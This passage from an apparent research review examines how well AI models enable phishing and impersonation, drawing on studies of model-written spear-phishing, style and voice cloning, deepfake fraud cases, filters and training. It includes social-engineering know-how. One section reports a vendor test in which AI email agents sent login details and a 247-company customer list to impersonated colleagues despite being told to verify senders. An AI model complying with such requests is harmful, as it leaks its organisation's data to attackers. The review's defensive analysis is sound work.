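Many real attackers don't tailor their messages either. Bethany and colleagues cite an analysis of 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organizations, in which most lateral phishing used generic content. A shared template is therefore a fair imitation of a common attack, though it can't show what a model would achieve with more knowledge.

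The supervisor's name seems to have mattered far more than who wrote the text. Across both authors' emails, 21.5% of recipients clicked when the sender was the supervisor, 8.4% when it was the events address and 4.7% when it was the unfamiliar employee. The rates for data entry were 10.9%, 3.3% and 1.1%. But the topic changed along with the sender, so these gaps can't be attributed to the supervisor alone. Job offers were the most common phishing scheme at this university, and many employees had probably seen one before, whereas a request about professional development is routine. The Indiana study avoided this problem because the friend and the stranger sent the same message.

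The university also invited the 463 people who had entered data to fill in a questionnaire, and 34 did. On a scale of agreement from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.77 for whether the internal address had influenced their trust, 4.51 for whether they had felt confident about the sender's identity, and only 3.43 for urgency. Some said they had looked for spelling mistakes or checked the sender's address, but neither check helps against a well-written email from an internal account. Others had happened to discuss professional development with their supervisor earlier that day, so even a generic request can look personal by coincidence. These answers come from 7% of the people who were deceived and from nobody who resisted, so they can't show how the two groups differed.

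Employees who supervised others fell for the supervisor's email less often. Of these, 19.0% clicked and 6.5% entered data, compared with 22.0% and 11.7% of everyone else. But they clicked on the eclipse email almost twice as often as other employees (13.7% against 7.5%), so they weren't more cautious in general. Perhaps they had a better idea of what a request from a superior normally looks like, though the data can't confirm that.

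The 21% for GPT-4's supervisor email can't be compared directly with the click rates in the Braunschweig trial, where staff had received a warning and the emails came from outside the university.

### Mentioning a coworker without posing as one

An attacker can also gain a target's trust by naming one of the target's colleagues. GPT-4o did this in many of the 1,436 emails it wrote for Francia et al.'s survey of 180 employees.

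The share of people who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% at the lowest level of workplace detail to 43.0% at the highest. Most of the rise came at the last step, which added the coworker and a shared project. The rates at the two middle levels, 36.4% and 36.3%, did not differ clearly from the rate at the lowest.

After the survey, the researchers sorted the emails by apparent sender:

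| Apparent sender | Emails rated | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Department or other entity | 258 | 31.0% |
| Named person | 878 | 35.1% |
| Named person who mentioned the coworker | 300 | 47.3% |

The 16-point gap between the first and last rows may not be due to the coworker's name alone. All 300 emails in the last row come from the highest level of detail, where GPT-4o also had instructions to include the shared project, the job title and a responsibility. Any of these might have made the emails more persuasive. GPT-4o also chose the senders itself, so the emails from departments may have had duller stories or more suspicious requests than those from named people.

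The published figures allow a rough check. At the highest level, participants chose the link for about 154 of 358 emails. Of those choices, 142 were for emails in which a named person mentioned the coworker, which leaves about 12 for the other 58 emails, or 21%. GPT-4o had the same information for those 58 emails, yet participants chose their links less often than at the three lower levels, where the combined rate was 35%. More information apparently wasn't enough to make an email convincing, which suggests that the coworker's name helped.

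But the 58 emails are few and unusual. GPT-4o was instructed to mention the coworker in every email at this level, but in these 58, either a department was the sender or a named person wrote without mentioning the coworker. An email in which a personnel office casually discusses one employee's project may sound odd. The comparison is a reason to run an experiment in which researchers assign the sender and the amount of detail separately.

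Among survey participants who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If employees behave this way at work, security teams would receive fewer reports of the most personal messages, which could make those messages harder to detect.

None of the 1,436 emails posed as the coworker. Francia and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's safety training may have discouraged this, or that the idea may not have come up because the instructions never named the coworker as the sender. Their data don't show which explanation is correct.

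### When familiarity backfires

A familiar detail helps only if it is right, and the recipient usually knows the facts better than the attacker. Francia and colleagues asked participants to explain why they had found emails convincing or unconvincing. Of the 329 comments on personal details, 220 were favourable, and most of the others concerned details that were wrong or vague. One email asked a participant to bring lesson plans, which their job didn't involve, and another mentioned an events team that the participant's employer didn't have.

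The channel can reveal that a message is fake even when every fact in it is correct. Of the 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative. Participants said that a colleague would have called, or that they would look for a shared document in Microsoft Teams rather than follow an emailed link. A model that works from public pages is unlikely to learn these habits, because few organizations publish them.

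Requests drew 161 comments, about three quarters of them also negative. People distrusted requests for passwords or sensitive documents, as well as routine tasks that weren't part of their job. *User Context* (Greene, Steves and colleagues, 2018) likewise uses the recipient's work context to help explain who falls for phishing, based on four and a half years of exercises in a real workplace.

Tone had mixed effects. A casual email seemed genuine to someone whose office writes casually, while others objected to flattery, stock phrases or greetings too formal for their workplace.

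All these comments concern emails that did not impersonate the coworker. When an email does impersonate a known contact, the recipient can compare it with how that person usually behaves. Suppose Mara Lind gets an email in her director's name that asks her to confirm her password for the seed database. If the director has never dealt with the database and usually walks over to her desk, the email contradicts what Lind knows about him. The same request from an unknown technician would contradict much less. Francia and colleagues expect direct impersonation to be more persuasive when it is accurate and more suspicious when it contains mistakes, but they had no such emails to test this.

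An accident in the Indiana experiment suggests that a phishing email can work even when it contains mistakes. Jagatic and colleagues had planned another group, whose members would receive a message that a friend had forwarded from a circle of friends. A programming error sent the message to the wrong people, so the 260 students in this group got an email that addressed them by someone else's name and that they had supposedly started themselves. Even so, 139 of them (53%) entered a valid login. That is 18 percentage points below the rate for the correct email from a friend (interval about 11 to 25 points), but more than three times the rate for the email from a stranger. The error may not account for the whole drop, because the forwarded message was also a different kind of email.

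The survey and the accident are consistent if people notice more mistakes when they are looking for them. Francia and colleagues told participants that the emails were simulated phishing and asked them to explain their judgments, whereas the students were reading their ordinary mail.

### The test that is still missing

No published trial appears to have had a model write to real employees as a specific person they know, using information about that person. The main obstacle is ethical, because such a trial would deceive the recipient, as phishing tests normally do, and also use the name of someone who may never have agreed to it.

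The Indiana experiment used the addresses of 810 such people. Some heard from puzzled friends and concluded that their computers had a virus, and some may have changed their passwords or installed security software for no reason. The campus support centre received 30 complaints, a small number for 1,731 participants, but the angriest critics wanted the university to fire or prosecute the researchers. Asking for consent in advance would have changed how people behaved, so the university's ethics board waived the requirement. *Designing and Conducting Phishing Experiments* (Finn and Jakobsson, 2007) discusses the problems of consent, deception and debriefing that such studies create for ethics boards.

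Later researchers have been more careful about third parties. Francia and colleagues treated coworkers' names as personal information about people outside the study and asked participants to give only first names. Czybik and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming an attacker outside the university who writes from external addresses.

A realistic test with a model would also be difficult because the model might need the impersonated person's own messages to write convincingly in their name. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university that trains a model on its staff's emails and then uses it to phish them, and presents this as an ethical problem.

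These objections make the experiment hard but not impossible. The university that worked with Bethany and colleagues already ran monthly phishing exercises, and a committee of more than eight people, from areas including legal affairs, human resources and research integrity, approved the texts beforehand. An employer with a similar programme could ask supervisors for permission to use their names, which would remove the most obvious complaint.

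It could then divide their staff at random into three groups. The first would receive a generic email in the supervisor's name. The second would receive an email on the same topic, also in the supervisor's name, that a model had written using information about the supervisor and the recipient. The third would receive the generic email from an employee they didn't know. Comparing the first and third groups would show what the supervisor's name adds, and comparing the first and second would show what the model adds. With about 1,140 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 21.5% to 26.5%. The smaller of Bethany and colleagues' two supervisor groups had nearly 1,500 people.

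## How well can a model imitate one particular person?

The experiments on apparent senders put a known person's name on a text that almost anyone could have written. Imitating the person takes more than that, and an impostor may manage some parts of it and fail at others. Suppose someone wants to pass as Mara Lind's co-author:

- **Name.** The message carries the co-author's name, and perhaps the right address.
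- **Style.** It reads the way the co-author writes, down to the greeting and the punctuation.
- **Knowledge.** It fits what the co-author knows and would want, such as which of their joint papers is late.
- **Voice and appearance.** On a call, the impostor sounds and looks like the co-author.
- **Persistence.** The imitation holds up when Lind writes back with a question.

Anyone can copy a name, and using a familiar one can get many more people to respond. Researchers have mostly tested style, knowledge, voice and persistence separately.

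### Can authorship software tell the difference?

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models could imitate the writing styles of 400 people. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, then wrote its own version of the text from the summary. Software trained to judge whether two texts share an author compared the model's version with the original. Four of the models also wrote versions from the summary alone.

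| Kind of text | People imitated | Judged same author, with samples | Judged same author, without samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 150 | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 100 | 17–21% | 8–10% |

On emails, models that had never seen the person's writing passed about 85% of the time, probably because the summary gave them the same content as the original. Writing samples raised the pass rate by only about 11 percentage points.

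In a harder test, the software had to pick the author from all 150 email writers. Its top five candidates included the right person for 80% of genuine emails, 56% to 62% of imitations based on samples, and 27% to 29% of imitations written without samples. The samples therefore conveyed some of a person's style, but giving the models ten instead of two made little difference.

The models did much worse with casual writing. Close colleagues often write to each other casually, so the scores for forums and blogs may be a better guide to workplace chat than the score for emails.

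In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three product reviews by each of 100 Amazon customers, about 2,100 words per person. They asked the models to imitate each customer in a review of a different kind of product, so that matching the samples' content could not help. An imitation succeeded if the software rated it similar enough to the samples to be by the same person. Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The other three models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.2, never succeeded.

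These customers should have been easy to imitate. The researchers had picked people who wrote so consistently that any two of their own reviews passed the same test, and they found that most of the models copied consistent writers more easily.

Gemini led largely because it copied. Its reviews repeated about 700 sentences word for word from the samples under each of two sets of instructions, one of which told it not to copy. The customers repeated only 58 sentences between one half of their reviews and the other. Copying might not matter to an impostor, since a colleague's stock phrases help make a message sound familiar. But a request to Lind about a particular seed shipment needs new sentences, unlike a remark about being happy with a purchase, which suits any product.

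Results from other software tests differ on how successful a determined attacker could be. Zeng and Nini (2026) found in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* that simply instructing a model to imitate someone did not fool established authorship verification methods. Gupta and Ishihara cite a more elaborate attack that succeeded in up to 78% of cases.

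None of these results shows what a colleague would notice. Software can detect patterns that readers miss, as it did with GPT-4's text messages. An email is usually much shorter than a 700-word review, so the imitator has fewer chances to make a mistake.

### Can friends tell the difference?

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked strangers and friends to judge imitations of one volunteer. The volunteer contributed more than 72,000 private messages spanning ten years, and the researchers used them to build five imitations with a small model of 7 billion parameters. For each of 60 questions, judges saw the volunteer's real answer mixed with the five generated ones and ranked all six by how likely the volunteer was to have written them.

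Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked some of the imitations first at least as often as the real answer. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation. An imitation can therefore convince strangers but fail to convince friends, although this study covers only one volunteer, twelve judges and a weak model. The friends also had an easier task than Lind would, because she would see a single message in her inbox with no genuine one to compare it with.

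Training the model further on the messages made it sound more like the volunteer, while letting it look up old messages helped it give the volunteer's opinions. The imitations that combined both techniques did best.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested whether a system could pass as a particular person in conversation. They built the system to imitate one of the paper's authors, again using ten years of messages, and recruited 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. In each round, a judge chatted by text with two hidden partners for up to ten minutes and then decided which was the author. When the partners were the author and the system, judges chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the partners were the system and a friend pretending to be the author, and judges chose the system in seven.

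Neither result differs clearly from guessing, but friends may still be considerably better than chance at telling the system from the author. They chose correctly 13 times in 20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%. If their true accuracy were 65%, a study would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from guessing.

The rules also made imitation easier by banning personal questions, which a suspicious colleague would ask. The researchers feared that a question about last year's birthday present would make the game trivial. Players instead discussed set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

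Even with a lot of information about someone, a model may not be able to predict what that person would say next. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies by Peng and colleagues in which models received each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and then predicted that person's responses to other tasks. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.20 with the real responses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. A model with no information about the individual did only modestly worse.

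### Do listeners take a cloned voice for the real one?

Voice imitation is further advanced. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used commercial software to clone 220 voices from two recordings each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same" for:

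- 100% of pairs in which one person spoke in both clips
- 83% of pairs that combined a real voice with its clone
- 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices.

Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or generated, a task where guessing would be right half the time. They recognized about 61% of the clones but mistook about a third of the real voices for clones.

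*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) ran a larger test with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same speaker 59% of the time. For two real recordings of the same person, the figure was only 69%. Those recordings came from separate interviews, and a person's voice varies from one occasion to another. By this measure, the clones were 10 percentage points less convincing than the real voice. Listeners also judged 26% of pairs from different speakers of the same gender and a similar age and background to be the same person.

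Most listeners in these studies didn't know the speakers well, if at all. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a study that also used unfamiliar voices, cautions that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the original well. The direct evidence on this is thin:

- López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, had 28 listeners sort real from cloned clips of celebrities. They were right 77% of the time when they knew the voice and 74% when they didn't, which is no clear difference. But hearing an actor on television is not like speaking to a colleague every day.
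- In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of a friend's voice. They found the clones equally or less trustworthy, while strangers tended to rate the same clones higher than the recordings.
- *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) simulated scam calls in the cloned voice of a friend or relative, which appeared to come from that person's own number. The seven pairs of participants found the calls highly persuasive. The study is too small to give an error rate, and the familiar number may have helped as much as the voice.

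The results for video are mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did only slightly better than chance at spotting fake videos of someone talking, but also a large study of political speeches in which people were right at least 80% of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites a review of 56 studies that found people detect deepfakes (AI-generated or altered recordings) inconsistently.

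### What happened in real cases?

In May 2025 the FBI warned that attackers had been posing as senior American officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages to build rapport with targets before getting into their personal accounts. Many of the targets were current or former officials. Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025) reported that in July someone used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio. A State Department cable warned that information could be exposed if the targets were compromised, but this doesn't show that any were. CyberScoop reported that the FBI later traced such activity back to 2023 and said the targets included officials' relatives and personal acquaintances. It is well established that attackers use generated voices, but the warnings don't show how often the voices fooled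 people who knew the official.

In 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong received an email in the name of the London-based chief financial officer, asking for secret payments. Lupa.cz's *Přesvědčit oběť, aby peníze poslala sama* (2026) says the employee suspected phishing and sent nothing. The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video meeting with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Afterwards the employee made 15 transfers totalling £20 million. Arup has confirmed that the colleagues on the call were deepfakes, according to ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do*. Lupa.cz reports that the deepfakes answered the employee's questions, but police have apparently never found the culprits, so it is unclear whether software or people supplied the answers.

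*Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (Biometric Update, 2026) cites a Reuters report that fraudsters stole €95 million from Fideuram, an Italian private bank. The bank's chair received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the parent company's chief executive, then a call in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer. The chair presumably knew the chief executive well, but may have been less familiar with the lawyer, the only one of the two whose voice the fraudsters cloned.

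In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with stealing about $129 million from businesses between July 2024 and February 2026. The charges have not been proved. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* describes the alleged method. The group chose accounting staff who could approve large transfers and sent them confidentiality agreements in the chief executive's name. It then called them, using AI to reproduce the executive's voice and sometimes face. The false executive referred the employee to a supposed lawyer, who gave the payment instructions. One of the accused mostly played the lawyers himself, from a handwritten script, according to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026). The indictment does not name the AI tools.

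If the allegations are true, AI supplied the voice and face while people chose the targets, invented the story and did much of the talking. They also referred the employee to a lawyer, which reduced the time they had to spend imitating the executive. An accounts clerk may never have spoken at length with the chief executive, and would have had even less basis for judging an unknown lawyer.

These cases can't show how often such imitation works, because successful frauds and large losses attract the most attention. The indictment, which lists six thefts worth about $32 million in total, gives a rough idea of how often the whole scheme succeeded. If the group's other thefts were of similar size, it succeeded about 24 times, but prosecutors say it targeted thousands of businesses. Many of those attempts may have failed before anyone heard a cloned voice.

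### Does convincing impersonation require general intelligence?

A model might be able to pass as a particular person before it has general intelligence, which roughly means the ability to do most of what people can do, because a short message reveals little about its writer. To fake two lines from Lind's director asking her to look at a document, a model needs correct grammar, a plausible request and the right name, but not the director's judgment, memory or sense of humour. Lind supplies those herself, because she reads the lines as his and puts any oddity down to haste.

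The evidence suggests that a single message can fool people without closely imitating its supposed sender. GPT-4's generic note in a supervisor's name got about as many clicks as a human's, although the model knew nothing about the supervisor. In the 2005 Indiana experiment, even the email that addressed students by the wrong name fooled many of them. But forged messages like that one worked long before language models, so their success is better evidence of how little recipients check than of what machines can do. AI has added more to voice imitation, since a fraudster can now sound like a particular executive without any talent for mimicry.

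The counter-argument is that close colleagues don't judge each other on one message. They share unfinished business, old jokes and private arrangements, little of which appears in public data, and every reply gives the impostor another chance to get something wrong. If each exchange has a probability *d* of exposing the impostor, the probability of surviving *k* exchanges is

(1 − *d*)ᵏ.

If an impostor has a 10% risk of being detected in each exchange, the chance of going undetected is 90% for one exchange, 59% for five and 12% for twenty. In practice, the risk won't stay constant. It may fall as trust grows, or jump when the recipient becomes suspicious and starts asking questions.

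The friends in Guo and colleagues' study give this counter-argument some support. So do the employees in Francia and colleagues' survey who grew suspicious when an email got a detail of their work wrong. A chatbot can gain trust in conversation, as it did in the simulated pig-butchering scam, where participants came to trust it more than a human. But it was playing a new acquaintance, so they had no real person to compare it with.

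The counter-argument is weaker if the impostor has more than public data. Someone who has taken over the co-author's mailbox can read about the late paper and copy the co-author's usual greeting. Guo and colleagues' imitations used ten years of private messages and still failed to convince friends, but they ran on a small model. Wellyanto and colleagues' system had a similar archive, and friends' accuracy in spotting it was close to chance, but the friends weren't allowed to ask the questions most likely to expose it. Neither study tested whether an impostor with a strong model and private messages could deceive a close colleague who was free to ask anything.

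## How often does a click lead to access, and what prevents it?

An impostor who wins a target's trust still has to turn it into something useful, such as a working password or an approved payment. For an email that asks for a login, this takes four steps. The mail system has to deliver the message, the recipient has to click, the recipient then has to disclose a password, and the password has to be enough to open the account. The chance that one email gets through all four steps is

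*d* × *c* × *s* × *a*,

where *d* is the share of messages that arrive, *c* is the share of those recipients who click, *s* is the share of clickers who enter a password, and *a* is the share of those passwords that let the attacker in.

In an invented example, an attacker sends 1,000 emails and 90% arrive. Of the recipients, 10% click, 40% of those who click enter a password, and 25% of the passwords work. The attacker gets 90 clicks, 36 passwords and 9 accounts, so 0.9% of the emails lead to access. If a better model doubled the click rate while the organization halved the share of passwords that work, the attacker would still get 9 accounts.

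With malicious software the chain can end at the click, and with a payment request the recipient's approval takes the place of the password.

A more convincing message may also make people who click more likely to enter data. In the lateral phishing trial at the American university, about half of those who clicked on the supervisor's email then entered data, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the unfamiliar employee's.

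### One click among 20 people

Many attackers need only one account in an organization. If each of 20 people independently clicks with probability *p*, the chance of at least one click is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. The table shows this chance for the click rates from the Braunschweig trial. The last column uses the assumption from the invented example that one click in ten leads to access.

| Email | Click rate | At least one click among 20 people | At least one account opened |
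|---|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 3.9% | 55% | 8% |
| Automated spear-phishing | 10.0% | 88% | 18% |
| Human spear-phishing | 24.2% | 99.6% | 39% |

(The 10.0% counts messages sent and the other two rates count messages delivered, but this hardly changes the results.)

If one click were enough to gain access, the human author and the automated system would both probably succeed, so the human would have only a small advantage. If only one click in ten leads to access, the human author's chance of success is more than twice the automated system's.

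Twenty colleagues don't really decide independently. The first person to recognize the fraud may protect the rest by warning them or reporting the email. Colleagues who receive the same pretext are also likely to react in similar ways. Suppose half of all pretexts are poor and get 2% of recipients to click, while the other half are good and get 18% to click. The average click rate is still 10%, but the chance of at least one click among 20 people is 33% with a poor pretext and 98% with a good one. The average of those two chances is about 66%, well below the 88% in the table.

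Click rates vary widely with the pretext. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed ten simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, sent to 19,789 employees during 2023. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in a false request about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked the link in a false notice about vacation policy.

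Some employees also seem to have been more prone to click than others. Over the eight months of the study, about 12.7% of messages led to a click. If every message had carried that same chance, roughly 64% of employees would have clicked at least once, but only 56% did. Still, because more than half of the staff clicked at some point, going a few months without clicking is weak evidence that someone will recognize the next email.

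### How many people go on to enter a password?

The largest recent datasets come from companies that sell simulated phishing. Fortra's *2025 phishing simulation benchmark report*, published in 2026, covers about 14 million recipients and reports a click rate of 5.42% and a password submission rate of 1.99%.

Dividing the second figure by the first gives 37%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of clickers who also give away a password, because the two rates may not cover the same messages. In gaming companies, for example, 16.4% of recipients completed a form but only 8.2% clicked, which would be impossible if both rates covered the same messages. Fortra may have calculated form completion only for campaigns that included a form.

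What people do after clicking can also vary widely, even when click rates are similar. Banks had a click rate of 5.2%, close to the average, but a form-completion rate of only 0.37%.

Pistachio's *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) covers 123,692 users, of whom 1.57% gave away login details in their first simulation. The risk grows with repeated messages. Over a year, 28.5% of users in IT departments clicked at least once, so technical knowledge does not guarantee safety. Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (2026) reports that construction departments did worst, with 41% of users clicking at least once and a "leak rate" of 16%. If both figures are totals for the year, about two fifths of the people who clicked also gave away login details at some point.

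None of these figures shows how many of the passwords would have let an attacker in.

### What happens when the attacker keeps talking?

Scammers can use a conversation to build trust before making a request, which a single email doesn't allow. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated part of a romance-baiting or "pig-butchering" scam, which ends with the victim putting money into a false investment. This is probably the experiment behind the press report on chatbots and such scams.

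The 22 participants came mainly from a university community. For seven days, each messaged two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a system that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for most of the conversation, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training. Participants believed that both partners were people and that the study was about how relationships form online. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

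The compliance rate was 46% for the model (about 10 of the 22 participants) and 18% for the human partners (about 4). Participants also reported trusting the model more and sent it most of their messages.

The gap in compliance may well be real, but a sample of 22 is too small to establish it. Everyone met both partners, so the paired results suit McNemar's exact test. By that test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many people complied with both partners.

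Another difference was that the model recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some participants may have found the model's app more useful. The human partners were also not professional fraudsters. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice, so the result doesn't show that a model would beat them.

The participants had agreed to chat every day, but a real target can stop replying. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings. Criminals seem to consider the final request the hardest part. The researchers interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, who said that low-level workers build trust and then hand the victim to a senior specialist to get the money.

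In an earlier experiment, described in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) paid 240 people to take phone calls from a GPT-4-Turbo-based system that could hold a spoken conversation. Participants played employees of a fictitious company with access to invented information, some sensitive and some harmless. The system got sensitive information from 52% of them. The rate was 77% among those given no warning about such calls and 33% among those given the strongest warning. Each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

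The participants had nothing to lose by revealing an invented secret, so 52% is a poor estimate of how many real employees would comply. Some may have treated the warning as an instruction on how to behave in the study. That could explain why the strongest warning cut disclosure by more than half, while information about phishing cut clicks by only about a fifth in the field experiment at the Dutch ministry. The study had no human callers, so it didn't test whether the machine was more persuasive than a person.

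Data on phone attacks in real workplaces are sparse. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), an announcement by Keepnet, which sells phone simulations, quotes median click rates from Verizon's breach report of 2% for phone simulations and 1.4% for email simulations. Keepnet emphasizes that the phone rate is 40% higher, but the difference is only 0.6 percentage points, and Verizon had struggled to find companies that run phone simulations.

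### When the recipient is an AI agent

Some organizations now let AI agents read email, look up information and reply for employees, so an attacker may not have to deceive a person. *Phishing for Lobsters* (June 2026), a report from the data-security company Varonis, describes a test of one such agent, whose mailbox contained realistic but invented business data. The researchers tested the agent with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, under ordinary instructions and under strict ones that required it to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

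| Attack | Ordinary instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Team lead" asks for login details | Sent them | Sent them |
| "Colleague" asks for a customer list | Sent it | Sent it |
| False site offers a gift card | Opened the site and entered made-up details before recognizing the fraud | Refused |
| Malicious app asks for access to the account | Refused | Refused |

The agent was good at examining suspicious links and apps but poor at checking who was writing. The message from the "team lead" came from an outside Gmail address and described an urgent technical problem. The request for the customer list was casual and routine, and the agent sent out data on 247 companies. Neither attack needed a link or a false login page, because the agent found the information itself and sent it in reply.

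Varonis distinguishes these attacks from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. The request in these attacks was visible and looked like ordinary business, so a defence that searches for hidden commands could miss it.

Varonis's test shows that instructing an agent to verify a sender may not be enough to make it do so. Varonis also concludes that agents are worse than people at noticing when a colleague's request is odd, but the test can't show this because it had no human participants and only four scenarios. Varonis sells data protection, and both models it tested are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

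Treating each employee's risk as independent is also less plausible when employees use agents. If 20 of them use the same agent with the same instructions, an email that deceives one copy will probably deceive most of the others.

Adding a section on email safety to the agent's instructions reduced failures in the less serious scenarios but didn't reliably protect login details. Varonis therefore recommends controls that don't rely on the agent's judgment. It advises having a person approve any message that contains login details, concerns money or goes to a new contact, and giving an agent that handles email from strangers access to only a small part of the organization's data.

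### Which protection weakens which step?

| Protection | What it reduces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Delivery | Well-written emails and stolen accounts |
| Training | Clicks and disclosures | A moment of inattention |
| Reporting | Further deliveries and clicks | People who have already responded |
| Login bound to the genuine site | The use of a stolen password | Payments that the real user approves |
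| Limited privileges | What one account is worth | Everything the account can still reach |
| Confirmation through a second channel | False payments and approvals | Requests that nobody checks |

### Can filters recognize the email?

Some filters detect almost no phishing emails, while others detect almost all of them. When Czybik and colleagues tested their attacks against the commercial filter at the university in Braunschweig, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. They exempted their server from filtering for the trial itself, so the click rates don't show how many emails would have got past a filter. But this filter would probably have made little difference, because it flagged so few emails in the test.

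Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of the phishing emails in the test by Heiding and colleagues. It raised no false alarms, but only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%.

Even a low false-alarm rate would matter in an office, where legitimate email far outnumbers phishing. If an organization receives 10,000 legitimate emails and 10 phishing emails a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 100 false alarms for at most 10 correct ones, and staff might soon ignore every alarm.

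In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with 14,672 spear-phishing emails that a model wrote for the profiles of 681 researchers. Two widely used spam filters, SpamAssassin and Rspamd, each caught fewer than 0.3% of them. A detector based on GPT-4 caught 76%, but it also wrongly flagged 9.9% of 2,103 legitimate emails from another collection.

The researchers' own tool, PiMRef, caught 86% of the spear-phishing emails and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the same legitimate ones. It checks whether the domain of the sender's address matches the organization the sender claims to represent. If the sender of Mara Lind's workshop invitation claimed to represent a well-known botanical society but used an unrelated domain, PiMRef would flag the email however well it was written.

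The test suited this method because the researchers kept only emails that impersonated real organizations. The tool can't detect a message from a colleague's stolen account, because the address is genuine. It could also miss an email from an invented academic at an invented institute, the kind of sender that the Braunschweig trial used.

Friendly conversation is even harder to filter. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 model-written romance-baiting conversations through three moderation tools, and none correctly identified any as a scam. One, Llama Guard 3, had flagged 97.6% of conversations in which a scammer made threats about taxes. The early messages in romance baiting contain nothing harmful for such a tool to detect.

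### Does training help?

UC San Diego Health randomly assigned its employees to a control group or one of four groups that saw different training material whenever they clicked on a simulated phishing email. Across ten emails, the average click rate was 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. If 20 people received an email and clicked independently at these rates, training would lower the chance of at least one click from about 95% to 92%. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

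Ho and colleagues found two reasons for training's small effect. Only about 10% of employees clicked in a typical month, so about 90% saw no training. Most of those who did see it paid little attention. More than half of sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than 24% of them. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. The emails weren't based on research about individual recipients, so the study can't show whether training helps against personalized ones.

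Training may be more valuable if it encourages people to report suspicious messages. In Fortra's simulations, 10.5% of recipients reported the message. If 20 people each had that chance of reporting, independently of one another, the chance of at least one report would be 89%, about the same as the chance of at least one click on the automated emails in Braunschweig. The outcome would then depend on whether the report or the click came first, and on how quickly the security team acted. Sophos, a security company, uses reports as its main measure for similar reasons and considers the number of clicks largely irrelevant in a real attack, according to its *phake phishing phundamental or pholly*.

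In Pistachio's figures, users who had been in a training programme for three months made 1.3 reports for every click, and those at twelve months made 1.8. But the two stages cover partly different people and there was no control group, so training may not have caused the difference. Users may also report the most personal messages less often, as employees did in the survey of 180.

### Logins, privileges and second channels

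Whether a disclosed password gives an attacker access depends on the login system. A one-time code stops an attacker who has only the password, but a fake page can ask for the code too and immediately pass both to the real site, as Fortra's report explains. The attacker may also obtain a session token, the data a website uses to recognize someone who has already logged in. SpyCloud's *Phishing Attacks Surge as Employee Data Is Exposed* (2026) warns that changing the password may not end the attacker's session. In a survey by SpyCloud, which sells protection against such attacks, 68% of security staff said they needed at least four hours to find and fix a confirmed exposure.

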